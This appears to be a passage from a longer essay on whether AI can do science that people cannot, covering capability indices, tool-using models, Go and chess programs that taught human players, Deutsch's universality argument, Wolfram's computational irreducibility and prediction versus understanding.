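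Part of their argument is that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly, but the correlations Epoch AI found are not weak. Epoch AI's analysis also partly answers their complaint that any weighting of tasks is arbitrary, because the weights came from the pattern of scores, so nobody had to decide how important each task was.

The common factor depends on which benchmarks were included. Nearly all of them are tasks that a language model can attempt on a computer, so the factor leaves out most laboratory skills. AlphaFold can't be run on most of them, though it has done more for biology than many of the models that can. The first component also leaves about half of the variation unexplained, though some of that is noise.

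Even the units of a capability index are partly a matter of choice. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. An index can therefore rank models sensibly without measuring how much better one is than another.

A single task can require separate abilities. In FrontierPhysics, Google's Gemini 4 Argon got the numbers right in 31.5% of its attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 33.3%. But only 8.3% of Gemini's attempts also met the essential criteria for the research and the paper, compared with 19.6% of Sol's. A physicist might choose either model for a calculation but would choose Sol for a publishable argument.

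Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. AI models could therefore share a common factor even if all of them were poor at something that scientists do well. A laboratory choosing between two general-purpose models for a new field can reasonably use their overall scores as a guide. But to estimate how many researchers a model is worth in that field, the laboratory has to compare it with people on work in that field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about this, even if the correlations are high.

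### Models that call specialised tools

A general-purpose model doesn't need to be good at every science if it can run specialised programs. It could use AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape, and would then only need to call it at the right time, enter the right input and assess whether the result is reliable. The Molecule.one project worked this way, using Gemini alongside a specialised chemistry system. Training such programs can take little data and computing power. Héloïse Stevance, a physicist at Oxford, told The Economist that training an AI supernova detector took only 15,000 examples and her laptop.

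Tests with general tools show a limited benefit. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), Zhu, Tian and colleagues gave models 71 unpublished physics problems of the kind a professor might set a new graduate student as a first research exercise. GPT-5 solved 5.7% by itself and 12.6% when it could run code and search the web. These scores are over a year old, and Artificial Analysis notes that the benchmark's developers have since released a revised set. In OpenProblemBench, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max solved 5 of 82 problems both with and without web access, but web access increased the number on which it made substantial partial progress from 59 to 68.

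A program that predicts structures or simulates materials could help more than a web search when it performs the missing step. It would help less with the most common failures in FrontierPhysics. The agents there could already run code and search the literature, but they mostly had trouble deciding what to calculate and whether to believe the answer.

Specialised models make that judgement more important, because they can fail on unfamiliar inputs without warning. Suppose a project needs 20 predictions from a tool that is right 95% of the time, and one undetected error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the project succeeds 36% of the time. If the general-purpose model catches and corrects four out of five errors, it succeeds 82% of the time. Catching them requires enough knowledge of the particular science to recognise that a binding site makes no chemical sense or that a storm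 is weakening when it should grow.

A model can use specialised programs to do routine work in many sciences, even if its skill in mathematics and code doesn't carry over, as long as the programs are reliable and someone has already worked out how to use them. On a new problem, the model still needs judgement in that field, whether it carries over from mathematics and code or comes from training in the field itself. Scientists can use the same programs, so a model that calls AlphaFold adds something of its own only if it chooses proteins or interprets predictions better than a biologist would, or gets through far more of them.

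## Could AI find what people cannot find or understand?

People may be unable to find a result, to check that it is right, or to understand why it is right. Any one of these can happen without the others. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit prime numbers, nobody can recover them from the product, but anyone given the primes can check them by long multiplication. This takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, or three weeks' work at five seconds each. Computers have checked every case in the proof of the four-colour theorem, but a long list of cases gives people little idea why four colours are always enough.

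AI would add a new research capacity if it found a result that no number of people could have found without it, even if any student could understand the result afterwards. For example, anyone could understand that Jupiter has moons once Galileo had seen them through a telescope.

Board games are a good place to look for results that people cannot find or understand, because AI indisputably plays them better than people do, and records of human games go back centuries.

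### How AlphaZero learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero (which also plays chess) started with only the rules and learned entirely by playing against themselves.

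AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. At first these outputs are random. Before each move, the program searches ahead along the lines of play that the network rates as most promising, then plays the move the search favours. The search corrects some of the network's mistakes, so this move is usually better than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the games' actual results, without rewarding it for playing like a person. The improved network guides a better search in later games.

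AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. If a game takes two professionals four hours, that many games would take about 20,000 person-years of work. Twenty thousand professionals could play them in a year, but each would learn mainly from their own games, whereas all of AlphaGo Zero's games trained the same network.

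In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. At that rate, we would expect one in 10,000 players in the same position to try it. AlphaGo estimated that Lee's best move in the game he won was just as unlikely.

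It is much harder to learn that such a move is good. If it raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%, players would need roughly 10,000 games with it and 10,000 without it to be reasonably sure of the difference, but the same position almost never comes up twice. People could therefore have found move 37 by accident and never known its value.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human go player has had a rating above 3,900, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a player 1,285 points behind would win about one game in 1,600. This is an extrapolation, because only games against other programs can measure a rating that high.

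After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master, the top-ranked player Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, which quotes him, also reports that AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 a few months later. People had by then studied Go for thousands of years, and many had done so full-time, so their failure to find AlphaGo's ideas is better evidence that AI could find what people cannot than their neglect of an obscure Erdős problem is.

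### What Go players learned from the programs

Professional players soon began to study with superhuman programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the effect using 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They used the program KataGo to estimate a player's chance of winning after the move the player made and after the move KataGo would have played. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

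The average score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before superhuman programs appeared, moves that created a sequence not found in earlier recorded games scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, these new moves improved by 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6, which almost closed the gap.

Memorising the programs' moves could explain only part of the rise in players' scores. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games no longer match any recorded sequence by move 21. Players' replies to moves that departed from the program's choice improved as well.

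Because KataGo did the scoring, players who came to share its evaluations would have scored higher even if those evaluations were wrong. But KataGo beats everyone, so its evaluations are the best available. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the new moves caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* cites a natural experiment that strengthens the case that the programs played a role. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the software, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. It also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years and that younger players improved more.

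The flat scores from 1950 to 2016 suggest that people would not have found these ideas by themselves even with several more decades of professional play. But *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a study of 300 years of matches in which human moves gradually came to agree more with those of a program like AlphaGo Zero, long before such a program existed. People were apparently moving in the same direction, though very slowly. Habit may also have held them back more than lack of ability. Lee said that AlphaGo made him doubt whether the moves he knew were right, and players might have progressed sooner if the Go world had encouraged such doubts. Adding more players trained in the same tradition would have helped less.

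### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's chess

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that chess players did not already have. The program can't explain its moves, so they looked for patterns in its network's internal values. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a simple pattern that was consistently stronger in one than in the other. They called each such pattern a concept.

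Many of these patterns represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a pattern, then tested whether it played better in other positions of the same kind. They also compared how well the network's internal values for human games and for AlphaZero's own games accounted for each pattern, and kept the patterns that AlphaZero's games accounted for better.

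They then tested the remaining concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct afterwards, on new positions |
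|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2.

In one position, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to provoke a black pawn into advancing, and then brought it back to that square. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad exchange. White came out ahead because the pawn's advance had exposed Black's king. Without that advance, White would have been losing. Players already knew how to provoke a weakness and sacrifice a queen, but this combination went against their usual principles.

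The study was small and had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, though players at this level already do so routinely. The selection also favoured concepts that another program could learn from examples, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

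The results are evidence that people can understand some of what AlphaZero learned, and the grandmasters' low scores beforehand suggest that the best players in the world had not found it. The results don't show whether players would have found it with another century of work. Even a perfect score would not have shown that the grandmasters could have found the concepts alone, just as following a proof doesn't show that a student could have discovered it.

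### Are human minds universal?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. He starts from the point, raised earlier against Bostrom, that a person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation a machine can. He adds that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that nothing restricts this process to particular subjects. On this view, an AI system might think faster or remember more, but people could eventually understand whatever it understood.

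The step from computing to understanding is the weakest part of this argument. A clerk could work through AlphaZero's arithmetic by hand and learn nothing about chess. Deutsch can reply that understanding is also a kind of computation, which the clerk's brain could perform if the clerk studied chess. This may be right, but nobody knows enough about how brains understand things to prove it.

*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* gives a reason to doubt that people are universal. Despite its many limits, human intelligence took people to the moon, which chimpanzees could not do. AI need not share the limits of biological brains, so a similar gap could open between AI and people. The comparison shows that one kind of mind can differ in principle from another, since no number of chimpanzees would build a rocket.

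But the chimpanzee comparison also mixes differences in brains with differences in culture. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and writing is about 5,000. An observer who had watched people for the first 290,000 years might have concluded that they, like chimpanzees, would never reach the moon. Their descendants did so with much the same brains, because language and writing let each generation build on the last. If people crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge in this way, there may not be a higher one.

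People can also state many problems they can't solve, while a chimpanzee can't state the problem of reaching orbit. There may be problems people can't state, but nobody could give an example. Grandmasters learned something from a few dozen AlphaZero positions, whereas a chimpanzee would learn nothing from a lesson on rockets, so in chess, at least, the gap between people and AI seems much smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and people. Nobody knows whether this would hold for a system that surpassed people at everything.

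Limits on reading time are easier to estimate. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for a 40-year career can read about 1.2 billion words. If the shortest explanation of a disease were ten billion words long, nobody could read it all in a career. Nine people could divide the reading, but none of them would understand the whole explanation.

Memory also limits what people can understand. Psychologists estimate that people can hold about four separate items in mind at once. People get around this limit by writing things down and by learning to treat a familiar group of items as one, as chess players do when they see a castled king instead of several pieces. This fails if nothing in the problem can be grouped. For example, 50 genes that all affect one another form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a biologist could list every group and still not see how the genes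 work together.

Deutsch would say that people can extend their memory with computers. That is reasonable if the computer only stores and displays information, but if an AI system has to do the understanding, this reply assumes what the argument is meant to prove. An explanation that takes a million years to learn is also useless to any scientist, even if people could learn it in principle.

Universality also bears more on whether people can understand an explanation than on whether they can find it. The search for an explanation can be far longer than the explanation. OpenAI's agents produced roughly 100 billion words while working on a 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. Reading those words would take one person about 80 careers, but a mathematician who studied two pages a day could finish the proof in four months. If AI goes beyond people anywhere, it will probably do so first with results like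 this, which are very hard to find but short enough to learn.

### Processes that nobody can shortcut

Some results may be equally out of reach for people and AI. Imagine a row of white squares with one black square in the middle. In each new row below it, a square is black if the square directly above it or either of that square's neighbours is black. After a million steps, the newest row will have 2,000,001 black squares, and we can work this out without drawing any of them.

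Under another rule, known as rule 30, a square is black if exactly one of these conditions held in the row above: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the square itself and its right neighbour was black. The rule is almost as simple, but the pattern looks partly random. Nobody knows a shortcut for finding the colour of the middle square after a million steps, so we have to work through them.

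In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram argues that natural processes are computations, and that many are as sophisticated as any computation a mind or machine can do. In general, even a superior intelligence can't predict the outcome of such a process without working through the steps. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility and concludes that AI will never completely solve science. The rule and a record of every step may also be the shortest explanation of such a process, in which case a more intelligent mind would have nothing deeper to understand.

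Wolfram's premise is a hypothesis, and it's hard to prove that a particular process has no shortcut. He also holds that every irreducible process has "pockets" of reducibility, which are features that take less work to predict. Scientists look for these pockets, and AI could find some that people have missed. For example, AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds, though before it succeeded someone could have argued that only a full simulation would work.

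Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find such shortcuts. He trained it on 32 million examples of how a pattern of this kind develops and had it continue new ones. It did well where the pattern was simple but usually got the details wrong where the pattern was complicated. The network had only about 800,000 adjustable values, far fewer than a modern language model, so its failure is weak evidence of what current AI can do.

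Wolfram obtained some of his other results with conventional computing. In 2000 he had a computer go through possible axioms in order to find the shortest one from which all of basic logic follows. The shortest then known used nine operations, and he found one with six. He says he would certainly never have constructed it himself. A discovery can therefore be beyond an unaided person without requiring AI.

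### Prediction without understanding

A machine that always predicted correctly would be extremely useful, but scientists would still want to know why its predictions were right. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, ask what it would take for a machine to understand something itself. They start from a definition by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, in which scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's typical consequences without exact calculation. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see, without calculating anything, that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because the molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

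Krenn and colleagues describe three ways in which computers can contribute to understanding. In two of them, people do the understanding, and the computer acts either as a microscope, simulating what no instrument can observe, or as a source of inspiration. For example, calculations on ammonia under high pressure turned up an unexpected crystal made of alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers recognised this as a kind of ionisation known from acids and bases, and chemists now apply the idea to other materials under pressure without running new simulations.

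The third possibility is that the machine itself understands. Krenn and colleagues propose that a machine understands a theory if it can recognise the theory's typical consequences without exact calculation and use them in a new context, or if it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. They also propose a test in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions both. The teacher has understood the theory if the referee cannot tell the quality of the teacher's explanations from that of the student's.

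By these standards, AlphaFold was an oracle, and they knew of no machine that had gained new scientific understanding by 2022. Current language models can explain known theories and answer questions about them, so some might well pass the test on textbook physics. Testing a model on a new theory would be more informative, because it could not have learned the explanation from people.

AlphaZero does not fit these conditions well. The grandmasters learned from it, but only after researchers had extracted its concepts and chosen positions to illustrate them. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) notes it is unclear whether a machine must itself understand anything to give people new understanding. The chess study suggests it doesn't have to, since well-chosen examples were apparently enough to teach the grandmasters.

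The condition about passing on understanding can be used to identify machines that understand what people can understand, but not to find out whether anything lies beyond that. Krenn and colleagues believe that a machine that truly understands something will always be able to explain it to people, even if it goes far beyond what experts know now. This assumes that Deutsch is right. They would therefore have to say that a machine didn't understand something if no person could learn it.

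Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry more that scientists will overestimate their own understanding. A researcher might train a model that predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy and conclude that she knows how it works. But even the most accurate model may bear little relation to the process that produced the data. For example, Liu and colleagues' best long-range predictor of orbits was the network that fitted Kepler's ellipses, which describe the shape of an orbit but not the force that produces it.

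Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people thought they understood a phenomenon better after hearing that scientists understood it, though they had learned nothing about how it worked. In another study, students who answered test questions with AI's help overestimated their own knowledge. These experiments did not test scientists using AI in their own research, so the size of the problem there is uncertain. Scientists confused prediction with explanation long before AI, but Messeri and Crockett think AI adds to the danger because researchers may trust it as a superhuman colleague, especially outside their own field, where they are less likely to notice a result that is too good to be true.

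Researchers can test their understanding by predicting, without the model, what will happen when conditions change. A meteorologist who knows that warm seas fuel tropical cyclones would expect a strong cyclone to keep growing over warm water when upper winds are calm. The FourCastNet version trained on data without strong cyclones forecast the opposite.
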